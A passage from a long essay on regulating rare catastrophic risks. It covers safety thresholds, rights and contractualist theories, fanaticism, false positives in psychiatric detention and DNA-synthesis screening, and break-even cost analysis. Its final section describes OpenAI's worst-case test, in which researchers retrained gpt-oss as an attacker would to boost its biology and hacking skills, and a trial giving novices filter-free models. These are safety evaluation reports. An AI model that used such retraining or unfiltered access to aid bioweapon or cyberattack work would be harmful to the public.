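Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a milder criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It would regard the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending this to larger accidents in simple proportion would require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. That sets a separate limit on large accidents but, unlike the Dutch formula, does not give each death more weight when others happen at the same time.

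Both criteria apply to single sites, and nobody designed them for a million deaths. If we extend them that far anyway, the Dutch limit is 1 in 10^15 a year and the British limit is 1 in 100 million. Hazard A exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of 100 billion and the British limit by a factor of 10,000. Neither criterion would count Hazard B, because its victims die one at a time. A regulator who reasons this way will give little weight to the argument from low risk when the harm would come all at once.

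It isn't obvious that she should. Each person who dies in an attack loses as much as each person who dies in an accident. Suppose the same money could prevent either half of B, saving 50 people a year, or a tenth of A, saving an expected ten. A regulator who gave a death in A more than five times the weight of a death in B would spend the money on A, and on average 40 more people would die each year as a result.

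The best reason for treating catastrophes as worse is that they do more damage than the initial death count includes. Hospitals fail, supplies run out and survivors lose whole families. But a regulator can count these harms directly. If the collapse of hospitals after A would kill another half a million people, A's expected toll is 150 deaths a year, which makes A worse than B. Adding a general multiplier would count the same harm twice.

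### Rights, fear and compensation

Every rule so far has compared totals or outcomes for the whole country. Many philosophers object that this overlooks the separateness of persons: a gain to one person does not cancel a loss to another. They would ask what one person may do to another, an approach that should appeal to a critic who speaks for harmless owners.

Risk poses a problem for such views, as Robert Nozick recognised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If every chance of harming someone violated her rights, nobody could drive without violating rights. He considered drawing the line at a fixed amount of expected harm, so that a graver harm would violate rights at a lower probability, much as in Feinberg's rule. But anyone who believes that stealing a penny violates a person's rights would have to set that amount at the value of a penny, and many ordinary activities would then violate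 rights because they impose more expected harm than that.

Nozick also argued that fear is a reason to prohibit some acts, even if the victims would be compensated. If people knew that anyone might assault them and pay for it afterwards, they would still be afraid, and those who were never assaulted would receive nothing for their fear. Hazard A could frighten 300 million people for centuries without ever happening. That fear would be bad for them, so a measure that reduced it would do some good, though people's fears don't follow the size of a risk very closely.

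His most useful idea here is that if the state disadvantages someone by forbidding her to do something that only *might* harm others, those who gain security should compensate her. One of his examples is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, although he might never have had an accident. On this view, a low risk of harm does not rule out compulsion if those it disadvantages are compensated.

In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that theories of this kind can regulate ordinary risks. The usual proposal is that conduct is wrong if it seriously harms somebody and breaches a duty of care. She thinks the harm requirement cannot separate good risks from bad ones, because imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen before and after the event. The duty of care could separate them, but only if someone specifies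 which precautions it requires. In her view, most writers never do, and those who try end up weighing costs against benefits across different people ("aggregation"), which they had set out to avoid.

Fried leaves out intentionally harmful conduct, since nearly everyone agrees that the world would be better without it. Her challenge therefore applies to the product's seller rather than to the attacker in hazard A. The seller is doing something useful and knows that it carries a risk.

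### Safety without a cost-benefit test

Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, answers that American law already uses other standards. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires pesticide residue to be low enough that there is reasonable certainty of no harm, whatever the cost. The Clean Air Act requires the greatest achievable reduction in hazardous pollutants. Keating interprets such feasibility standards as requiring an industry to reduce a significant risk as far as it can without endangering its long-term survival. Both standards can require more safety than a cost-benefit test would.

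He defends them by arguing that harms and benefits are not symmetrical. A crippling injury interferes with nearly anything a person might want to do, but few benefits add as much to what she can do. So a small saving for many consumers does not easily justify a serious injury to one worker.

Keating's argument depends on whether the risk to each possible *victim* is significant, not on whether most owners are harmless. In both A and B that risk is 1 in 3 million a year, or about 1 in 40,000 over a 75-year lifetime. In the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case, the leading opinion suggested that a reasonable person might find a 1 in 1,000 risk of death significant, and that a 1 in a billion risk clearly was not. The risk in A and B falls between those two figures, which are very far apart. A test of significance is also a threshold, so it has the same problem with splitting and adding risks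 that Lundgren and Stefánsson describe.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists hold that a policy is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They compare individual complaints without adding them up. With risks, they must first decide whether a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the event (*ex ante*) or on what actually happens to somebody (*ex post*).

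Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the *ex ante* view with a case about a million children who will all die of a virus unless vaccinated. The first of two vaccines would save every child but leave each with a lasting disability. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Each child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick thinks we may choose it, although about 1,000 children will die. Sophia Reibetanz had argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know a policy will kill somebody, that person's complaint should have the full weight of a death, even if nobody can yet say who the person is. On her view, we should choose the first vaccine.

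Critics of the *ex ante* view also describe a state that draws lots and forces the losers into deadly medical experiments. If the research saves enough lives, the scheme improves everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick replies that the state must be able to justify each step to each person at the moment it acts, and after the draw the losers can object. So if a state imposing a compulsory measure first identified a few harmless people and then sacrificed them for everyone's safety, it could not defend itself by pointing to their earlier prospects.

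On the *ex ante* view, residents have the same complaint about A as about B, since their risk is the same. The *ex post* view gives the stranger result that A is much less serious than B. In B somebody is certain to die, so there is a complaint with the full weight of a death. In A there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anybody will have such a complaint, and if complaints don't add up, it makes no difference that a million people would share it. This ranking helps the critic a good deal, but many people will take it as a reason to count the number of people harmed after all.

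Waisman tries to meet Fried's challenge with an exact rule. He imagines a city of five million people that is building a bridge with 2,000 workers from elsewhere. A safety net would cost $10 million and save one life, so at $5 million a life it fails a cost-benefit test. But it would cost each resident only $2, and it would cut each worker's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a reduction worth $2,500 to each worker. Waisman compares the $2 with the $2,500 and concludes that the city should buy the net. In general, he would require precautions up to the point where the next one would burden each payer more than it would help each person at risk, or would endanger the activity itself.

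His rule has the opposite effect when a few people pay to protect a great many. Removing hazard A is worth about $1.67 a year to each resident, which is one three-millionth of $5 million. Suppose a compulsory measure would remove it at a cost of $10 to each of the ten million owners, or $100 million in total. The measure is worth $500 million, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails Waisman's rule because $10 is more than $1.67. His rule is therefore about the best principled basis a critic could find for the argument from low risk.

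But the result depends on who pays. If all 300 million residents shared the $100 million, each would pay about 33 cents for protection worth $1.67, and the measure would pass. This is very close to what Nozick recommended, because those who gain security would compensate those who lose something for it. Under Waisman's rule, the only remaining objection would be to burdens that money cannot move from one person to another, such as the loss of privacy or of the product itself.

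### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a legislator sets no threshold below which a probability is too small to count, it seems that anyone could justify any compulsory measure by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states it for losses as well as gains: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

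Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is to avoid. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

They point out that one can build the same sequence with losses, starting with the certain death of 100 people. A 99.9 per cent chance that 1,000 people die seems worse, and a 99.8 per cent chance that 10,000 die seems worse again. If we keep going, we end with a tiny chance of an unimaginably large disaster, which must be worse than the 100 certain deaths. A state should then accept 100 certain deaths, or an equally bad burden of compulsion, to avoid that tiny chance.

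There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unattractive:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the conclusion.
- A *timid* theory rejects one of the steps, so that at some point a slightly higher probability of disaster is at least as bad as any increase in its size.
- A *non-transitive* theory denies that if one prospect is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must be worse than the third.

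De minimis thresholds are a kind of timidity, and so is the view that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that view because additional years of misery don't seem to matter less and less.

Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism. He considers a donor with $2,000, who can either save one life for certain by buying malaria nets or fund research that has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse. He objects, for example, that a theory without fanaticism may make today's choices depend on events that nobody can now affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. If total value has a ceiling, for instance, good lives in the past bring the total closer to it, so another good life now adds less.

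These arguments are difficult to answer, but most of the disasters that legislators discuss are far too probable for them to matter.

| Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 330 | Median expert forecast of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Bottom of Righetti's range for an epidemic in one year |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold, and hazard A |
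| 1 in 67,000 | Yearly benefit of a measure that prevents 1 per cent of Righetti's central risk |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's threshold |
| 1 in 27 billion | Average yearly chance that a person in Righetti's table carries out an attack |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |

Even Righetti's lowest estimate is above Buffon's threshold, so taking deliberate epidemics seriously does not require fanaticism. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same point about human extinction, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure is a personal judgement. It covers accidents and governments as well as lone attackers, so it is not an estimate of misuse alone.

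A critic can fairly reply that a measure should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk. If a rule prevented 1 per cent of the epidemics in Righetti's central estimate, it would lower the annual risk by about 1 in 67,000, which Buffon would ignore. But ignoring such small reductions raises the problem of splitting again. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignored her own tiny chance, nobody would fire, even though together they would probably have succeeded.

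The worry about fanaticism becomes serious at probabilities somewhere well below one in a million. At that scale, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually much larger than the calculated probability, and no record of past attacks could show whether the estimate is a thousand times too high. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a reply to claims about such tiny probabilities. It resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that another god might reward the opposite behaviour. If somebody says that releasing a model has a one in a quadrillion chance of ending humanity, it is about as easy to imagine that banning the model would prevent a discovery that saves humanity.

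The worry about fanaticism is also limited if we count only people alive today. A 1 in 2 quadrillion yearly chance of killing all eight billion of us amounts to 0.000004 expected deaths a year, and at $5 million a life, preventing it would be worth about $20 a year. A probability that small leads to a fanatical conclusion only if we also count the people who would otherwise have lived in the future. With 10^16 of them, the same chance amounts to five expected lives lost a year, and there is no obvious limit on how many future people to count.

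Even then, it would not follow that the state may do whatever it takes to prevent the disaster. The dispute over fanaticism is about which prospects are better, and Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that people always ought to choose the best one. A legislator could agree with Wilkinson about which prospects are better and still accept Savulescu's absolute view that the state may take only so much from a harmless person, however large the disaster.

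## Counting false alarms and choosing the least restrictive measure

A limit on what the state may take from a harmless person matters most when officials cannot tell who is harmless. When dangerous people are very rare, even an accurate test flags mostly harmless people, so testing everyone and burdening only those flagged would not avoid the problem.

### How many harmless people a good test flags

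Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and clears 99 per cent of harmless ones. A population of ten million contains 100 dangerous people, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000 people. The test therefore flags more than 1,100 harmless people (false positives) for each dangerous person it finds.

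When the base rate is low, a simple formula gives almost the same answer:

false positives per dangerous person found ≈ f ÷ (b × s),

where f is the share of harmless people the test flags, b is the base rate and s is the share of dangerous people it catches. Here that is 0.01 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9), or about 1,111. If dangerous people were ten times rarer, the number would be ten times higher.

A person the test flags is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as the average person, but her chance of being dangerous is still only about 1 in 1,100.

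Catching every dangerous person would only reduce the ratio to 1,000 to one. To flag no more harmless people than dangerous ones, the test would need far fewer false alarms, at most 9 for every million harmless people. Under the 3/n rule, testers would have to try it on about 330,000 harmless people without one false alarm to be confident that it met that limit. Measuring how many dangerous people it catches would be even harder, because there are only 100 in the whole population and few of them will volunteer for a study.

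A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate, 81 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, and a third such test reduces these to 73 and 10. In practice the mistakes usually overlap. If a questionnaire flags someone because he is angry and isolated, he will probably worry an interviewer for the same reasons.

The ratio also leaves out how much harm each dangerous person would do. If each would kill one person, the state would have to detain about 1,100 people to save one life. If each would kill 1,000 people, detaining about 100,000 people would save 90,000 lives, or nearly one per person detained. Critics therefore can't rule out detention just by pointing to a thousand false positives for each dangerous person, but supporters still have to explain what the state may do to the people falsely identified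 as dangerous.

### Detaining patients to prevent killings

Psychiatrists have argued about this problem for years, because many countries allow hospitals to detain patients who might hurt someone. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports an objection from the psychiatrist George Szmukler and others. They argue that violence is so uncommon among people with mental disorders that even a highly accurate assessment would wrongly label many patients as dangerous, and hospitals would restrict them unnecessarily.

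Homicide is the hardest case. *Schizophrenia and Violence*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found five studies that compared homicide by people with psychosis and by the general population. About 0.3 per cent of people with schizophrenia had committed a homicide, against 0.02 per cent of the general population. Although the pooled odds were almost 20 times higher, about 99.7 per cent of the patients had killed nobody, which weakens the case for detaining people because of their diagnosis.

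On these figures, about 300 of every 100,000 people with schizophrenia would kill someone over a period like those in the studies. An assessment that identifies 70 per cent of them and clears 70 per cent of the other patients would flag 210 future killers and 29,910 other people. If hospitals detained everyone it flagged, they would detain about 143 people for each killer they stopped. With the much better test from the first example, they would detain fewer than five.

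The public often worries most about killings of strangers. If strangers were the victims in one in ten of the killings that detention would prevent, hospitals using the weaker assessment would detain about 1,400 people to prevent one killing of a stranger. That number somewhat exaggerates the case against detention, because the same detentions would also prevent nine killings of relatives or acquaintances.

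So the answer depends heavily on how accurate the assessments are, and a government that detains people based on a tool's results should at least know its error rate. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, count more than 200 tools for assessing the risk of violence in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry, and note that staff typically have to use them. They also say that research on risk assessment has lagged behind research on treatments, which criminal justice has begun to test in randomised trials. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed how well such tools predict violence after patients leave secure hospitals, because the extent and quality of the evidence were uncertain.

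*Systematic review and meta-analysis of homicide recidivism and Schizophrenia* goes further and calls very rare events impossible to predict. It looked at people with schizophrenia who had already killed once, whom most people would expect to be dangerous. Austria recorded no second homicide in 25 years and New Zealand none in 30. This shows that an obvious warning sign can be a poor guide to what someone will do after treatment. But these patients had presumably received treatment, and doctors had judged them fit for release, so we can't conclude that every such patient would be safe without supervision.

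Wrongly detained patients lose a great deal. *Exploring pathways to compulsory detention in psychiatric hospital* describes detention as often traumatising and cites a cost of about £18,315 each time. Hospitals in England detained people 51,312 times in 2022–23, according to *Exploring pathways to compulsory detention and ways to prevent repeat compulsory detentions*. The law also allows detention for the patient's own health or safety, so that total may include people who posed no danger to others. Black people were four times as likely as white people to be detained, so any mistaken detentions probably affect them disproportionately.

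*Schizophrenia and Violence* found the same 0.3 per cent risk of homicide among people diagnosed with substance abuse as among people with schizophrenia. A state that used this figure to detain only the patients with schizophrenia would also have to justify treating the two groups differently. That hospitals can treat schizophrenia is a reason to offer treatment, but it supports detention only for patients who need treatment and cannot decide for themselves.

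Assessing patients for detention also changes the doctor's role. *Throwing Away the Key*, a lecture on preventive detention, discusses three psychiatrists in Victoria, Australia, who questioned whether clinicians should assess offenders for supervision after their sentences end. They feared that doctors would become "agents of supervision, social control and monitoring". If patients come to see doctors that way, some will hide their symptoms, and the state will lose the information it wanted.

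Hospitals can use the same assessments in a less harmful way. Singh, Grann and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, followed 13,806 discharged Swedish patients for up to 33 years to develop a simple tool that identifies those at very low risk, so that doctors can spare them a long assessment. If the tool makes a mistake, somebody misses an assessment, but nobody loses their freedom. Its success rate needs careful reading, because a tool that called everyone harmless would be right about homicide 99.7 per cent of the time.

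The review of repeat homicides recommends treating psychosis early and helping patients who misuse drugs or alcohol. This may prevent some killings without anyone having to predict which patients would commit them, and the other patients benefit from the treatment too.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA that a company has made to order. Most of these customers are honest, but a few might want genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen orders. They check whether a requested sequence is associated with a pathogen or toxin. If it is, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

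False positives may outnumber true ones by even more here than in the first example. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and screening catches 90 per cent of malicious orders and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Companies would investigate 10,000 honest orders a year, or about 11,000 for each malicious order caught. But if each investigation took a day and cost $200, the total would be $2 million, or $2 per order received. Detaining 10,000 people at the English price would cost about £183 million, and all of them would lose their freedom.

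Screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away a sale. Gammack complains that companies take on these burdens voluntarily while competitors who skip screening can win the order. A compulsory rule would remove this disadvantage for careful companies, which is why they are asking for one. Established companies may also like rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks.

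On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy these materials from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), and keep records for at least eight years, much as Mill's poison sellers had to keep a register. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027.

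A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and her violation can count against her whole institution. The rules are technically a condition of the grant, so a laboratory can avoid them by refusing the grant. But a university biologist who depends on federal money may have little choice but to accept them.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the Senate bill would direct the Secretary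 of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers.

Britain has so far relied on guidance it published in October 2024, which covers all users and providers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that the guidance asks providers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to update customer information every 18 months. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering legislation.

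The European Union has no fully harmonised compulsory screening, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations between the EU institutions had not begun.

### Why the same error rate can be acceptable in one case and not the other

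Detention and DNA screening suggest that a low base rate is a strong reason against placing a severe burden on people singled out by a weak test, but a much weaker reason against placing a light burden on everyone or on producers. This is in large part because the burdens differ in severity, but also because mistakes are easier to find and correct in DNA screening. If a company flags an honest customer's order, the customer can usually explain what it is for, and the company can then release it. A patient detained in a hospital cannot prove that she would never have killed anyone. Even after she leaves, nobody knows whether detaining her prevented a killing or was a mistake, so officials may never find out how often they are wrong.

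But the distinction is only a rough guide. A ban on synthetic DNA would single nobody out, but it would stop a great deal of medical research, and the fact that nearly all customers are harmless would be an excellent reason to reject it. The university booster mandates also bound everyone equally, but that did not make their side effects acceptable. A severe burden on one person can be fair if the evidence against her is strong, as when police find that someone has bought explosives and written down a date.

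A light burden can also become a serious one. Under the American policy, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A mistaken flag that leads only to a phone call does the customer little harm, but if it stays in a police file and turns up when she applies for a job or a visa, a weak test has had serious consequences for her. Legislators can prevent this by limiting who sees the reports and requiring officials to delete those about orders that turn out to be innocent.

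A burden on producers may also reach their customers through higher prices or refusals to sell. A supplier that fears a penalty for filling one bad order, but faces none for refusing a good one, has a reason to turn away unfamiliar customers. This could shut out a small laboratory without a well-known university's name behind it. A right of appeal and a deadline for resolving each flag would help.

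### The break-even probability

A regulator can combine most of these considerations in a single calculation. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judge a security measure by four things: the losses from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that the measure removes, and the measure's cost. Since the likelihood is usually the hardest to estimate, one can leave it out and ask how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

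break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed).

If an attack would cause $10 billion in losses and a measure costing $50 million a year would remove a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 0.05 a year. The measure is worth its cost if, without it, an attack would happen more than once every 20 years.

According to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, direct spending on American homeland security was $85 billion higher in 2009 than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next table shows how many attacks a year there would have to be without this extra spending to justify the cost, assuming it halved the risk. Figures above one are rates rather than probabilities.

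| Loss from each attack | Break-even number of attacks a year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 170 |
| $100 billion | 1.7 |
| $5 trillion | 0.034, or one every 29 years |

The last row roughly represents an attack that kills a million people, with each life valued at $5 million. Spending that looks absurd as protection against ordinary bombings may be reasonable against a catastrophe, provided that it halves the risk of one. Airport searches, for example, may stop bombers but do nothing about a virus.

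The cost has to include what harmless people lose. For 2009, the same source adds $10 billion for passenger delays at airports and $3 billion for additional road deaths among people who drove to avoid those delays. With other indirect costs, these bring the total to $132 billion and raise every figure in the table by more than half.

Even detention can look cheap if we leave out such losses. At £18,315 a patient, detaining 143 people to prevent one killing costs about £2.6 million, which many governments would pay to save a life. But a short stay in hospital doesn't remove a risk that lasts for years. If hospitals held all 143 for only one year, patients would spend a combined 143 years confined to give one person perhaps forty more years of life.

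DNA screening does much better. The average epidemic in Righetti's estimates kills 2.5 million people, a loss of $12.5 trillion at $5 million a life. If compulsory screening cost $100 million a year and removed a tenth of the risk, its break-even probability would be 1 in 12,500 a year. Even Righetti's lowest estimate of the risk, 1 in 5,000, is higher than that. But if attackers could easily get round the screening, so that it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1 in 125. That is higher than his central estimate of about 1 in 670, so the measure would fail. The cost and the shares of risk removed are illustrations, but they show that supporters of a measure need good evidence about how much risk it removes.

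### Suitability, necessity and balance

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a law restricts people's rights too much. If the law has a legitimate aim, they ask whether it helps achieve that aim (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it equally well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the burden (balance).

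DNA screening could fail if buyers can avoid it by ordering from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States may adopt its standards. Within the United States, a policy that covers only federally funded laboratories is less restrictive than a law for everyone, but it may miss the people it most needs to reach. A broader rule could then be more proportionate, because it would add a small burden and remove much more of the risk.

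*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, describes similar doubts among scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover other ways of altering DNA. She considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help in natural epidemics. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Screening makes an attack less likely, while vaccines and hospitals reduce the damage from an epidemic, so a government has good reason to support both.

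The necessity test is hard to apply because a milder measure rarely achieves exactly as much as a stricter one, so a government could defend almost any ban by showing that it removes slightly more risk. A regulator can avoid this by comparing the extra risk that the stricter measure removes with its extra cost. Mueller and Stewart compare security measures with their alternatives similarly. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) cites their observation that America's air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's entire counterterrorism budget, as an example of spending that might do more good elsewhere.

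Suppose that light screening costs $100 million a year and removes 10 per cent of the risk of Righetti's epidemic, while a stricter system costs $2 billion a year and removes 12 per cent. Considered alone, the strict system has a break-even probability of 1 in 750, so it just passes on his central estimate. But compared with the light system, it costs an extra $1.9 billion a year and removes only another 2 percentage points of the risk, so the break-even probability for the extra spending is about 1 in 130. On his central estimate, the regulator should choose the light system.

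Balancing also means considering who bears the burden, because a measure can pass the break-even test and still ruin a few people. Nozick's remedy, compensation, works when money can replace the loss. If the state paid $100 to each of the 10,000 customers whose orders it wrongly delayed each year, it would spend $1 million and have a reason to improve the screening. The American policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older synthesisers already in laboratories, but does not require it. A legislature that wanted those machines out of use could order their replacement and pay the owners.

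Compensation works much less well for detention. Because nobody can tell which patients would have been harmless, the state would have to pay all or none. It should probably pay all of them, since nearly all gave up their freedom for other people's safety, but they cannot get back the time they lost. The state should therefore need much stronger evidence about a particular person to detain her than to delay her order.

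## Measuring what an open-weight release adds to the risk

A break-even calculation needs an estimate of how much risk a measure removes. A rule against releasing an AI model can remove at most the marginal risk of the release, which is the risk that the release would add, because an attacker without that model can still use textbooks, search engines and already published models.

### Comparing the world with and without the release

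Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the usual method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists their six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
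2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For the first step, Zhang suggests describing the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The second step allows for substitution. Suppose attackers using a new model would kill an expected 1,000 people a year, but nine in ten of those deaths would have happened anyway because the attackers would have used an older model. The release then adds 100 deaths a year, which is the most a ban could prevent. The fifth step matters because defenders adapt. If a model finds flaws in software, companies can use it to fix their own software, so the added risk may not last.

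Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives dangerous advice but not check whether a search engine gives the same advice. They think this explains much of the disagreement about open models, because researchers focused on different steps in assessing the risk and made different assumptions. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

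There is no agreed baseline for measuring the risk that an open-weight release adds. A closed model may be able to do everything a new open model can, but its developer can refuse requests and ban users. A regulator should therefore compare the help an attacker could get from the open model with the help they could actually get from the closed one, which may be much less than the closed model's test scores suggest.

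### Small additions that build up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, raises an objection to relying on marginal risk alone. Many increases in risk that are each acceptable can add up to a large one, as can many risks that each fall below a de minimis threshold.

Take Righetti's central estimate of about 4,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers, and suppose that a regulator allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than 5 per cent. The first release adds 200 deaths a year. After 20 such releases the total is

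4,000 × 1.05^20 ≈ 10,600 deaths a year.

The regulator has accepted an extra 6,600 deaths a year, although every release complied with her rule. The rule fails because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. She could instead compare every release with the risk at a fixed date, or cap the total increase. But a cap is hard on the developer whose release would exceed it, since that model may be no worse than those she has already allowed.

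When two developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds nothing to the risk, because the other model will be available anyway. They are in the same position as Brennan's sharpshooters, since no single sharpshooter's bullet affects whether the child dies. If the regulator has authority over both developers, she should compare releasing both models with releasing neither. If one developer is abroad and outside her authority, the other has a much better excuse.

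### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, the company's researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

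In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but on most tests a Chinese open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the retraining. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

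The retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test. In exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

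This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests on the day of release, because a determined attacker will modify the model. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds to what those models already offer. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and most of the tests measure harmless skills that an attacker would need rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

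Wallace and colleagues also warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They expected even small open models might cross the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests on a computer cannot show whether a model helps people do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial by Active Site whose results forecasters had tried to predict. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally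 block dangerous biology questions.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

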